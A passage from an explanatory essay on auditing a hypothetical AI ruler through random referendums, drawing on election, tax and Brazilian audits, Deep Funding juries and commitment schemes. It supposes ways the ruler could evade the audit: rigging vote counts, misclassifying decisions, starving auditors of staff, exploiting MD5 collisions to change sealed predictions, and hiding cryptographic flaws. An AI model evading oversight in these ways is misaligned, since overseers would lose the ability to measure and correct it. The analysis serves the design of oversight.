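| Dice rolled after the counties upload their files | Draw held after the ruler seals its predictions |
| Bipartisan board reads a paper ballot | Voters settle a held-out decision |
| Discrepancy that shrinks the winner's lead | Miss |
| More rounds, then a full hand count | Escalation to more referendums, then loss of powers |

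The manifest gets less attention than the dice, but it often takes more time. Fuller and colleagues point out that errors in the listed batch sizes can invalidate an audit if they are about as large as the margin. In their model, if officials have to count every batch by hand to prevent this, making the manifest takes up 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose getting rough batch sizes by weighing or measuring the stacks, then counting a random sample of batches to check whether the machine's own figures are accurate. Auditors of an AI ruler could similarly look for decisions missing from its register by checking samples of records that the ruler doesn't keep, such as treasury payments.

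Colorado's auditors draw from ballots that have already been cast, so checking one more is a small job, and the marks on it don't change between election day and the audit. A referendum has no result until people vote, and the campaign beforehand takes money and the voters' time. Checking another round of ballots takes days, but holding another round of referendums could take months, during which opinion may shift. The auditors of an AI ruler would therefore have more reason to start with a large sample, although each unnecessary referendum would also take far more money and time than checking an unnecessary ballot.

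A bigger difference is that all the ballots in a contest count toward a single result. If the machines misread ten cards in a contest that yes won by thousands of votes, the errors do no harm because yes still won. Each of the ruler's decisions has its own result, so each wrong prediction of consent does its own harm. Even if the ruler passed its audit, the wrongly predicted decisions that the draw left out would still go ahead.

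In Colorado, officials must complete the audit before they finalize the results, according to Verified Voting. The AI ruler's decisions that weren't drawn for a referendum would go ahead without waiting for the referendums to finish, because otherwise the government would stall for months at a time.

Colorado's guarantee also depends on the full hand count. Its auditors treat the result as unproven until the sample confirms it, and if the sample never does, they count every ballot. Nobody could hold 10,000 referendums a year, so an audit of the ruler needs a different last step. The ruler could lose its power to act on predicted consent, with elected officials taking over those decisions. The risk limit would then be the largest chance that a ruler with an unacceptable miss rate keeps this power. This guarantee is weaker than Colorado's because taking away the power prevents future misses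 but doesn't identify past ones, while a full hand count corrects a wrong result.

The audit of an AI ruler would be stricter than Colorado's in one respect, because chance would pick which decisions to audit. Colorado draws ballots at random, but the Secretary of State chooses the contests, and the risk limit applies only to those contests. The Secretary has to consider how close each contest was and any cause for concern, but also whether the county clerks can finish in time.

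### The paper underneath

A risk-limiting audit checks the machine count against the paper ballots, so it can't detect a problem with the ballots themselves. Colorado law defines an incorrect outcome as one that a full recount would contradict, according to FindLaw's *Colorado Revised Statutes Title 1. Elections § 1-7-515. Risk-limiting audits*. If someone had replaced a box of ballots before the count, the machines would read the false ballots correctly, the audit board would agree with the machines, and a recount would produce the same wrong result. For this reason, Rule 25 requires sealed containers and an unbroken record of who has had custody of them, and the board must check the seals before it takes out a ballot card.

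*Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Republicans in six counties refused to sign off on the results of the November 2026 midterm elections. Boulder County's Republicans complained that the audit covered only contests won by wide margins, and that the board certifying the results could not verify the chain of custody or the security of the software. One of them, David Brown, said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing, and the county clerk called the refusal a political stunt. The refusal did not affect the results, which the state had already certified. Still, Brown was right that comparing ballots with machine records cannot by itself show that the ballots are genuine.

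The referendums on an AI ruler's decisions would need the same protection. If the ruler controlled the vote-counting machines, it could report a majority for every held-out decision and never record a miss. Voters would have to mark paper ballots, people independent of the ruler would have to guard them, and each referendum would need its own audit.

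## Random audits of taxpayers and of Brazilian mayors

Random audits of people can be used to estimate how common cheating is, and they can also deter it. A taxpayer who expects an audit may fill in a return more carefully, and a mayor may steal less, whereas a voting machine counts the same way whether or not an audit is coming. Either is possible without the other, since secret audits with no penalties would still measure cheating, and a letter that makes people fear an audit can reduce it without measuring anything.

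### How the United States measures unpaid tax

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has audited random samples of individual tax returns since tax year 2001 under its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by Congress's auditors, describes the traditional method, in which the IRS sorted returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then drew returns at random from each group.

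The chance of selection differs from group to group, so the IRS can audit a larger share of returns where it expects more errors. It then has to weight each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection, which is the number of returns it represents.

Suppose a country has 900,000 employees and 100,000 self-employed people. The tax office audits one employee in 1,000 and finds an average of $100 in unpaid tax. It audits one self-employed person in 100 and finds an average of $4,000.

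- The 900 audited employees owe $90,000 between them. Multiplied by 1,000, that makes $90 million for all employees.
- The 1,000 audited self-employed people owe $4 million. Multiplied by 100, that makes $400 million for the whole group.

The estimated gap is $490 million. If the tax office left out the weights and multiplied the average over all 1,900 audits by a million taxpayers, it would get about $2.15 billion, more than four times the correct estimate.

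The auditors of an AI ruler could use the same weights if they put irreversible decisions to a vote more often than routine ones. But they would have to sort the decisions themselves, because a ruler that did the sorting could put a risky decision in the category least likely to go to a vote. The IRS has a similar problem because it has to group taxpayers by the income they report. GAO found that about 37% of those reporting losses or no income moved into a higher income category after an audit.

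### Why targeted audits can't do this

The IRS chooses most audits by picking returns that look likely to be wrong, which makes sense if the aim is to collect money. But the results can't show how common errors are among all returns, just as votes on decisions that protesters picked couldn't show the ruler's miss rate. A new kind of evasion that doesn't look suspicious would never appear in the results. Partly for this reason, the IRS uses its random audits to update the models that choose the targeted ones.

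In *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias* (2022), IRS researchers Roy, Collins and colleagues propose combining data from targeted and random audits, with a correction for how the IRS selected the targeted ones. This could supplement a small random sample but can't safely replace it, because the random audits are the best check on whether the correction works.

Even random audits miss some evasion, so the IRS compares examiners who handle similar returns and raises its totals to what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. This adjustment nearly doubles the estimate of income tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the adjusted figure is too high or too low, and they can't check by auditing the same taxpayer twice.

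An AI ruler's miss rate would be easier to measure in this respect, because an honest count of the votes would not miss a majority that a better examiner could find.

### A measurement that nobody has updated

The National Research Program's sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and about 4,000 for 2021, a decline the IRS blames on shrinking resources. Since tax year 2019, the IRS has also used AI models to help choose the returns. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups the models had helped define, and every return had some chance of selection. It picked the other 2,500 from returns where the models predicted a large change in the tax due.

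If the estimate relied on the 1,500 alone, its margin of error would be about three times as wide as with 14,200, other things being equal. Better grouping may recover some of that precision. But the IRS told GAO in May 2025 that it had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

The latest published figures still rest on audits of returns for 2014–2016. From those, the IRS (2024) projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022. It had scheduled an update for autumn 2025, but this is late, according to Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Johnson, who started the agency's current research programme, reports that its chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the method. The update still hadn't appeared by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap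 Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). (The $606 billion is what remains after late payments and enforcement.)

The random audits needed for future estimates may be late too. Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new audits from March until the end of September 2025 because it was unsure what resources it would have. That division's examiners also carry out the random audits, so the pause probably affected them. Holtzblatt's *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (2026) reports that one in four revenue agents left the IRS in the first five months of 2025.

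Johnson wants the IRS to give its researchers enough resources and independence to publish on schedule. An AI ruler's auditors would need the same protection, and the ruler should have no say over their budget or publication dates. Otherwise it could effectively end the audit by leaving it short of staff. Delay would also do more harm than in taxation. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in 2022, and after six years an AI ruler would probably be running on a different model from the one the auditors had measured.

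### Danish taxpayers and the fear of an audit

To test whether audits deter cheating, researchers need to compare people whose risk of being audited differs only by chance. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment, run with the Danish tax authorities on more than 40,000 people. The authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of it.

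The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports that the audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reports to the authorities, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. The American figures look similar. GAO reports that taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties supply substantial information on it, and about 55% when they supply little or none.

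Both the audits and the letters made people more honest about the income that only they reported. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that people audited in the first year declared substantially more the next year, and that letters had a larger effect when they threatened a higher chance of an audit. So the threat alone can change behaviour. But the researchers credit Denmark's low overall evasion mainly to third-party reports, which cover about 95% of income. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), they think people find it hard to cheat, rather than being morally reluctant to.

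Predicted consent resembles income that only the taxpayer reports, because the ruler is reporting on itself. The closest equivalent to an employer's report would be an independent poll or an unrelated AI's forecast for every entry in the decision register. Either would cost much less than a referendum. Neither is accurate enough to settle close cases, but either could expose a ruler that predicted 60% support for something only 40% of people wanted. A second AI would be less useful if it had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes.

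### Brazil's lottery for auditing mayors

Brazilian mayors are a closer parallel to an AI ruler than ordinary taxpayers are, because mayors govern and taxpayers have little power over their auditors. In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. The lottery excluded the largest cities and typically drew about 60 municipalities at a time. Auditors visited each one, checked how the local government had spent federal money, published their findings, and sent their reports to prosecutors.

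The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, so chance determined which of those audited in a later round had been audited before. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared the two groups and found that corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit. An audit also made later legal action against corruption about 20% more likely. Based on their model, the researchers attribute most of the fall in corruption to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

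Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, studied the threat of an audit rather than its aftermath. In 2009 the comptroller randomly chose 120 municipalities and announced that 30 of them would be audited a year later. This gave them an audit risk of about 25%, compared with about 5% for other municipalities. When the auditors came, the share of public purchases with irregularities was about 17 percentage points lower in the high-risk group, but the researchers found no evidence that the quality of basic health care had improved. The threat seems to have reduced the kind of misconduct that auditors could document and prosecutors could punish.

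An 8% fall is modest for a programme that could lead to prosecution. It also depended on a lottery, auditors and prosecutors outside the mayors' control.

### Why each draw should ignore the last one

An audit can also lead people to evade more tax for a while. In laboratory games, participants earn money, declare it for tax, and face a fixed chance of an audit in every round. Many declare less just after an audit, although the chance of another has not changed. The economist Luigi Mittone and others call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no second shell would land there. Some participants may instead be trying to win back the fine.

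The Danish taxpayers reacted in the opposite way, declaring more after an audit. One likely reason is that they didn't know their chance of being audited, so an audit made it seem higher. Players in a laboratory usually know the odds, so they learn nothing about the risk from an audit, but they mistakenly think another one is less likely to follow.

An AI ruler might well know too much about probability to make this mistake. The greater danger is a rule that makes the belief true. Suppose the auditors plan 100 referendums a year, and the random draw happens to use up all 100 by the end of October. The ruler then knows that nothing it does in November or December will go to a vote. Or suppose the auditors allow only one referendum on housing a year. After that referendum, the ruler knows that none of its housing decisions will go to a vote for the rest of the year.

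Each draw should therefore ignore which decisions were picked before. In a weekly batch of 192 decisions, each should have the same one-in-a-hundred chance whether last week's draw picked none or five, and whether or not it picked one on the same subject. The number of votes would then vary from week to week, which is inconvenient for the organisers. Auditors could still raise the rate after a bad set of results, as long as they set the rule for doing so in advance. The increase would depend on how people voted, not on which decisions had already been picked, so the ruler would still have no period when it knew its decisions were safe from a vote.

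### How large the penalty would have to be

Suppose a random draw sends 3% of decisions to referendums, and the ruler gains something each time it registers a decision that it knows voters would refuse. If it does this 100 times, it gains 100 times and gets caught about three times. For cheating to be a losing strategy, the ruler must lose more than about 33 times the gain from one such decision each time it gets caught. In general, the loss must exceed the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. This loss includes the gain the ruler misses when voters block the decision.

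The same rule gives these figures for other audits:

| Audit | Chance of selection | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| US individual tax returns for 2020 | 0.3% | 333 times the gain |
| AI ruler, one decision in 100 | 1% | 100 times |
| AI ruler, three decisions in 100 | 3% | 33 times |
| Brazilian municipality, ordinary risk | 5% | 20 times |
| Brazilian municipality, high-risk group | 25% | 4 times |
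| Danish taxpayer who got the 50% letter | 50% | 2 times |

Holtzblatt puts the American audit rate at 0.3%. If random audits were the only way to catch evaders, someone caught would have to lose about 333 times the gain to make evasion unprofitable on average. US law sets the penalty for civil tax fraud at 75% of the underpaid tax, so someone caught loses only 1.75 times the gain, and random audits alone would be a very weak deterrent. Most Americans still pay, partly because IRS computers compare returns with employers' reports, which makes hiding a salary much riskier than the audit rate suggests.

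For an AI ruler, even a penalty of 33 times the gain is too low, because it only discourages decisions that voters are certain to refuse. A decision with a 50% chance of refusal is half as likely to end in a miss, so the penalty would have to exceed 67 times the gain to discourage it. A penalty above 667 times the gain would be too large, because the ruler would avoid even decisions with a 95% chance of winning a majority, and much useful government would stop. A penalty of 200 times the gain would discourage decisions with more than about a 17% chance of refusal.

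The penalty would have to apply to honest mistakes too, because a single miss looks the same whatever caused it. If an honest ruler's register held 500 misses, a 3% draw would include about 15. If the ruler deliberately added ten more bad decisions, the expected number would rise from 15 to 15.3, a difference nobody would notice.

### What an AI ruler could lose

A fine would not deter a system that has no use for money, and neither would prison. Loss of power might, if the system's aims were easier to achieve in office. But if each decision had a 3% chance of being drawn for a referendum, even certain dismissal after one wrong prediction would only deter cheating worth less than 3% of everything the ruler expected to get from staying in office. A decision that helped it keep power permanently could easily be worth more than that. A ruler that cared so much about office would also have a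 strong reason to interfere with the audit.

The developers are easier to deter than the AI ruler. The company that supplies the ruler could post a large bond and lose part of it for every wrong prediction, as long as someone outside the ruler's control could collect the money. This would give the company a reason to build a system that predicts consent well, but it wouldn't necessarily give the system a reason to predict it well.

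Developers could also train the system on the results, adjusting it after each miss to make similar predictions less likely. This doesn't require the system to fear anything. If 3% of decisions were randomly chosen for a vote, developers could give each chosen decision a weight of about 33, as the IRS would for a return with a 3% chance of selection. On average, the training signal would then be the same as if every decision had gone to a vote. But with so few misses to learn from, the signal would be noisy, and training changes what a system does without guaranteeing that it does so for the intended reasons.

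The use of random audits to measure errors carries over to an AI ruler much better than their use as a deterrent. If the register is complete, the draw is unpredictable and the count is honest, the estimate of the miss rate doesn't depend on the ruler's motives. Nobody yet knows what an AI ruler would count as a loss, or how to make that loss 33 times as large as a gain. The auditors should therefore choose the number of referendums for the precision they need, and not rely on the referendums to improve the ruler's behaviour.

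## Ethereum's human juries for checking AI answers

Ethereum, a blockchain network whose supporters fund the free software it depends on, has come closest to trying such an audit on AI. Its co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes a method he calls distilled human judgement in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, a February 2025 essay on his website. The method is meant for cases with perhaps a million questions, too many for people to answer. A human jury carefully answers about a hundred of them. AI systems answer all million, and each system's influence on the final answers depends on how well it matched the jury. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a forum post from the Ethereum Foundation's lead on AI and public goods, compares the jury to a teacher who grades only 100 of 1,000 assignments.

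### Scoring and blending the answers

Deep Funding put the idea into practice and uses it to divide money between software projects. Jurors see two projects at a time, pick the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. The 2025 contest scored each model by its average squared error on the logarithm of that multiple, duemelin explains in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. On a logarithmic scale, a guess of twice the right multiple is as wrong as a guess of half of it.

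Suppose the jury has answered two questions and two models have answered all of them. The table gives errors in doublings, so an error by a factor of 4 is two doublings.

| | A compared with B | C compared with D | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 4 times (2 doublings) | 2 times (1) | |
| Model X | 2 times (1) | 4 times (2) | 1 |
| Model Y | 16 times (4) | 2 times (1) | 2 |
| Blend, 60% X and 40% Y | 4.6 times (2.2) | 3 times (1.6) | 0.2 |

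A blend of 60% X and 40% Y comes closest to the jury's judgment. Y is the worse model, but including it helps because it rates A too high and X rates A too low, so their errors offset each other. The organisers would then use the same blend for all the questions the jury never saw.

When many models are tested on few jury answers, some will match the jury by luck. If 1,000 models answered 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the best would probably get about 66 right. The winner's score therefore overstates its accuracy, and only new jury answers can show by how much. The audit of an AI ruler avoids this problem as long as the ruler seals one prediction per decision and nobody picks the best of many rulers after the votes.

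### What the pilots found

Buterin put up a $200,000 prize pool. *Deepfunding Jury Analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) covers 611 comparisons that 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. When two jurors judged the same pair, they picked the same winner 63% of the time for Ethereum's core projects and 89% of the time for a more varied list of supporting software. Jurors who took longer did not clearly judge better.

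kronosapiens concludes that the method is ready for wider use, but the numbers are small. The 63% comes from 60 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, which is what coin tosses would give, to 75%. Even if 63% is right, it limits what a model can achieve. When jurors split 75 to 25 on a pair, two of them will agree about 63% of the time, so a model that always knew the majority view would still disagree with one juror in four.

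Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes further problems with the early data. When comparing two projects, jurors typically rated one 5 times as valuable as the other, but the multiples that best fitted all their answers together were typically only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix, and that answer helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. Referendums don't have this weakness, because each person's vote counts equally. They also measure exactly what the ruler was predicting, whereas a few jurors give only a rough measure of what a project is worth.

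In late 2025 the organisers used about 700 comparisons to judge a contest between 30 models, then divided money among 45 projects according to the winning model's answers. They also ran a prediction market, where traders bet over $10,000 on how the jury would rate each project. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a larger round, with $350,000 for 98 projects, that now uses market prices to set the shares. The operators report about 500 jury evaluations but only $1,500 in trades. They argue that if a project bids up its own share, better-informed traders will profit by betting against it. But with so little money in the market, there may be few such traders, and each extra percentage point of the fund is worth $3,500 to the project. Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, warns in *Deep Funding* that this could make last-minute manipulation worthwhile.

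A committee of three, one of whom also helps to run the round, decides which evaluations count. The software used to run the round is also one of the 98 candidates for funding. There is no sign that anyone has abused these arrangements, but the auditors of an AI ruler should not be able to throw out a valid referendum result because they think the voters' reasons are weak.

Recruiting jurors was hard too. After a launch that Buterin publicized, about 50 people logged in to the new jury app and roughly 20 finished. They liked seeing an AI's preferred answer, which the app shows beside each question. But Niemerg based those answers on weights worked out by Gasquez, who had competed to predict juries. For the software each project depends on, the app fills in an AI's weights and asks the project's maintainers to correct them. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* guessed that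 most maintainers would change only a few numbers, and built a model around the AI's weights. A model like that can score well by predicting what the app suggests.

Another contest was a cleaner test because entrants had to forecast, before the funding round opened, how donors and organisers would divide $1.5 million in grants, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. The organisers report in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* that the best of 11 models had an error score of 0.016, compared with roughly 0.04 for random guesses.

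### How contestants gamed the scores

During the contests, entrants could submit repeatedly and see how each attempt scored against part of the jury's answers. The Omniacs.DAO team used those scores to infer the jury's answers. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the team describes deliberately fitting its 2025 entry to the public leaderboard. The entry finished sixth even after the organisers brought in answers they had kept hidden. The contest's judges noted that the team had also created dummy accounts. Another entrant's model reached the provisional top ten but won no points in the final ranking because of the hidden answers.

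For the next round, the team gave the job to ChatGPT and Grok. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes how Omniacs.DAO approached a question about how much of each project's value came from its own work. Omniacs.DAO submitted all zeros, then all ones, then all halves, and worked out the scoring formula from the results. It took the lead by answering 0.76 for every project, which required no knowledge of any of them.

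The seal on an AI ruler's predictions closes this route, since the ruler cannot revise one after seeing its score.

### Letting anyone force a ruling

Buterin would counter gaming by letting people challenge answers. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* describes his alternative to putting one AI in charge of decisions. Developers would enter competing models in an open market, anyone could trigger a spot check, and a human jury would rule on it. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe a version in which anyone who doubts a project's share can pay for a jury to evaluate it. They expect few people to pay, because the threat alone should discourage manipulation, as the threat of an audit discourages tax evasion.

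Swiss citizens have long had a similar power, called the optional referendum. Opponents of a new federal law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, and if they succeed, the law needs a majority in a popular vote. This process uses what the people affected by a law know about it, and it takes little effort when nobody objects.

Challenges are much better than random draws at finding errors. Suppose 500 of an AI ruler's 10,000 decisions would be misses. If opponents force votes on 200 decisions and win 120 of them, they have found 120 misses, whereas a random draw of 200 would have found about ten.

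But auditors can't calculate the miss rate from the 120 wins. Voters refused 60% of the challenged decisions, while the true rate for the whole register is 5%. The auditors can't correct for this because they don't know what the opponents overlooked. The same 120 wins could come from a register with 120 misses, all of them caught, or from one with thousands. Likewise, Swiss voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals that Barmettler gave to language models, but this doesn't mean they would reject half of all Swiss laws, since most laws never face a vote.

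Opponents would miss many decisions, because about 2,700 would be open to challenge at any time if 27 were made each day and each could be challenged for 100 days. A decision that takes a large sum from one industry would soon attract a petition, but one that costs everybody a little might not.

Random, unannounced checks avoid this bias, as Yeung and colleagues point out. They compare traders who don't know which cases will be checked to a student who has to revise every topic for an exam. But the same proposal also has the jury check cases where prices swing widely or somebody pays for a review, and the argument for random checks doesn't cover those cases.

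An AI ruler therefore needs both kinds of vote, counted separately. Decisions drawn at random have to stay in the random sample even if opponents also challenge them, because challenged decisions are the most likely to be misses. In the example, the 9,800 unchallenged decisions contain 380 misses, so sampling only unchallenged decisions would give an estimated miss rate of 3.9% instead of 5%.

### Why every option needs a chance

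Random selection also affects whether traders gain by forecasting honestly. In a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed, traders forecast the outcome of each option, and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) give the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market's forecast of the chance of finishing a project on time is 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert thinks the chances are 70% and 80%, and so can improve only the forecast for A.

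If the manager always hires the developer with the better forecast, an honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B and nobody finds out how A would have done. The expert does better by falsely lowering B's forecast to 65%. The manager then hires A, the expert earns a reward for improving A's forecast, and nobody can check the false forecast for B because B wasn't hired.

Suppose the reward is the reduction in squared error. If the manager hires A, the expert expects to gain 0.1², or 0.01, from moving A's forecast from 60% to 70%. If the manager hires B, the expert expects to lose 0.15², or 0.0225, from moving B's forecast from 80% to 65%. Suppose also that the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time.

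| Rule | Expected reward for honesty | Expected reward for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the better forecast | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hire it 90% of the time | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.0225 = 0.00675 |
| Same, with each reward or loss divided by the chance of that hire | 0.01 | 0.01 − 0.0225 = −0.0125 |

Only the last rule makes honesty the expert's best strategy. If the manager hires a developer with probability d, the expert receives 1/d times the usual reward with probability d, so the factors d and 1/d cancel out. The expected reward is then the same as if the manager could hire both developers and see both results, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice.

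This can't work if d is zero for either developer. Two experts who disagree only about a developer the manager will never hire expect the same reward from any given report, so no payment rule can make telling the truth strictly best for both. Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of options.

The manager must therefore sometimes hire the developer who looks worse, which they concede is "simply not credible behavior". Making this rarer increases the rewards and losses, and a 1% chance multiplies them by 100. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters need not know the exact rule for choosing, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a related quantity that people can observe whichever option they choose, so that they never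 have to pick the option that looks worse.

An AI ruler can either hold a vote on a decision or skip it. Each registered decision needs some chance of a vote, however confident the ruler is. If referendums were held only on decisions the ruler was unsure about, it could escape every test by claiming to be sure. Results from decisions that had a small chance of a vote have to count for more, just as the IRS gives more weight to returns from groups it rarely audits. Choosing at random does less harm here than in hiring, because it only means asking voters about something the ruler expects them to accept.

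The same reasoning applies to proposals that the ruler drops. A ruler that dislikes a popular proposal can predict that the public would refuse it, just as the expert talked down B. Rewarding honest predictions of refusal would therefore require putting a few dropped proposals to a vote.

Even then, the proof assumes that the expert cares only about the reward, not about whom the manager hires. An AI ruler that wanted a particular decision might accept a bad score to get it.

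### One ruler and no rivals

All these designs except the Swiss referendum rely on many competing predictors. Deep Funding's jury only has to show which models are better than others, and when one does badly, the organisers can shift its weight to the rest. A single AI ruler can't be compared with other models in this way, so the auditors must compare its error rate with a fixed standard, and a bad result doesn't give them a better predictor to use instead.

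*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes asking a single expert to recommend an action, with a reward that gives the expert the same interests as the person deciding. But nobody knows what reward would do this for an AI ruler.

A government could instead create rivals by inviting other AI systems to seal predictions for every decision in the register. Each referendum would then test all of them without extra votes. Rivals could also read all 2,700 decisions open to challenge and flag those they predicted voters would refuse. This would help less if the rivals were trained on the same data as the ruler, because they might then make the same wrong predictions.

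## Sealing a prediction before the vote

On 30 November 2007, almost a year before the election, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the next US president. They said they were keeping the name secret so as not to influence voters. To prove that they had already written it down, they published a string of 32 letters and digits calculated from the document containing it. They promised to release the document after the election so that anyone could repeat the calculation and check that the string matched.

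The proof was worthless, as they explained further down the same page, because they had prepared twelve documents that each named a different winner and all gave the same string. They listed ten of the names, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Al Gore, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, and held back two, presumably the front-runners at the time, Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani. "After the elections we can pick the right one," Stevens said in CWI's *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), a news item from his research institute in Amsterdam.

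Obama won, so if the three had kept quiet about the trick and released only the Obama file, everyone who checked it would have found a match. Each file contained only one candidate's name, so nobody could have told from that one that eleven other files existed.

### Why the fingerprint failed

The string was a hash, often called a fingerprint, the same kind of code that Colorado's counties upload before the dice roll. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. MD5, the hash function the three used, can produce about 3.4 × 10^38 different codes, but the number of possible files is unlimited, so some files must share a code. Cryptographers call this a collision. A hash function is safe for sealing predictions only as long as nobody can find collisions.

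In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors showed how to find collisions for MD5, which are different files with the same code. According to Stevens and colleagues, many practitioners expected little harm from this because the colliding files were gibberish. The three then found a way to start with any two documents and add meaningless hidden data to each until their codes matched. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one ordinary PC. Twelve documents needed eleven collisions, so about three weeks would have been enough. They first made eight documents, then added four as a precaution after the announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, which Al Gore shared.

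An AI ruler could make its predictions look more accurate by preparing just two versions of each, one confident and one cautious, with the same MD5 hash. It would publish the hash before the vote and reveal whichever version looked better afterward. In 2007, producing these pairs for 10,000 decisions a year would have taken about 55 PlayStation 3s running continuously.

A critic on a cryptography mailing list called the demonstration a "parlor trick" because no reputable certifier would vouch for a stranger's file containing a hidden image. In *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, de Weger (2007) agreed that a certifier might refuse and left readers to judge how likely that was. The objection is weaker for the audit because nobody can inspect a secret prediction before the vote. The auditors could at least require a short plain-text form with no room for hidden images.

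Stevens urged people to move to SHA-2, a newer family of hash functions. Collisions are much harder to find in SHA-2, but they still exist because there are more possible files than codes.

### Binding and hiding

A commitment scheme is the digital version of a sealed envelope. The sender publishes a seal and later releases a key that opens it. Damgård and Nielsen (2002) describe the two basic properties it needs. It must be binding, which means the sender cannot change the contents after publishing the seal. The 2007 trick broke this property. It must also be hiding, which means nobody else can read the contents before the sender opens the seal.

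A plain hash doesn't keep a short prediction secret. Suppose the ruler predicts the yes vote to a tenth of a percentage point and gives the probability of a majority as a whole percentage. There are only 101,101 combinations, so a laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random key to the prediction before hashing it, and to keep the key secret until the prediction is revealed.

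Either property can depend on limits to computing power, so that breaking it is possible but would take far too long. It can also be unconditional, which means that it holds even against someone with unlimited computing power. But no seal that the ruler simply publishes can have both properties unconditionally:

- If only one prediction fits the seal, the ruler can't switch to another. But someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible prediction with every possible key until one fitted, and would then have read the seal.
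- If several predictions fit the seal equally well, no amount of computing power can show which one the ruler meant. But a ruler with unlimited power could find a key for one of the others and open the seal with that.

For the audit, binding should be the unconditional property, because only the ruler has a reason to break it, and the ruler may be the most powerful computer there is. Campaigners, journalists and others who might want to read a prediction early would probably have less computing power, and they would have to succeed before the vote. They would also do less damage if they succeeded. An early reading could spoil some of the votes in progress, but a ruler that could change its predictions could secretly make its whole record look excellent.

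### What AI has done to cryptography

AI systems have recently begun to find flaws in the mathematics that cryptography depends on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The model also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

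In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, and they are not publishing their methods. An AI ruler that found such a weakness in the seals on its own predictions might keep it secret.

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) is more confident about the branch of cryptography that includes AES. He points out that the new attack works on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has ten, and thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack is perhaps more significant. Hash functions usually count as part of the same branch, so a modern hash with a random key may well be binding in practice. But the auditors don't have to rely on this, because some schemes are binding against any amount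 of computing power.

### A seal the ruler cannot break

Naor (1991), in *Bit commitment using pseudorandomness*, describes a suitable scheme. *Efficient Commitment Schemes with Bounded Sender and Unbounded Receiver* classes it among the schemes for the opposite case to the one in its title, where the sender has unlimited computing power and the receiver does not. It seals one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, at a time. With keys of 128 digits, it works like this:

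1. The auditors use dice to produce a random string of 384 binary digits, and publish it.
2. The ruler secretly picks a random key of 128 digits. It feeds the key into a generator, a public program that stretches it into 384 digits that look random.
3. To seal a 0, the ruler publishes the stretched key as it is. To seal a 1, it first flips every digit in the positions where the auditors' string has a 1.
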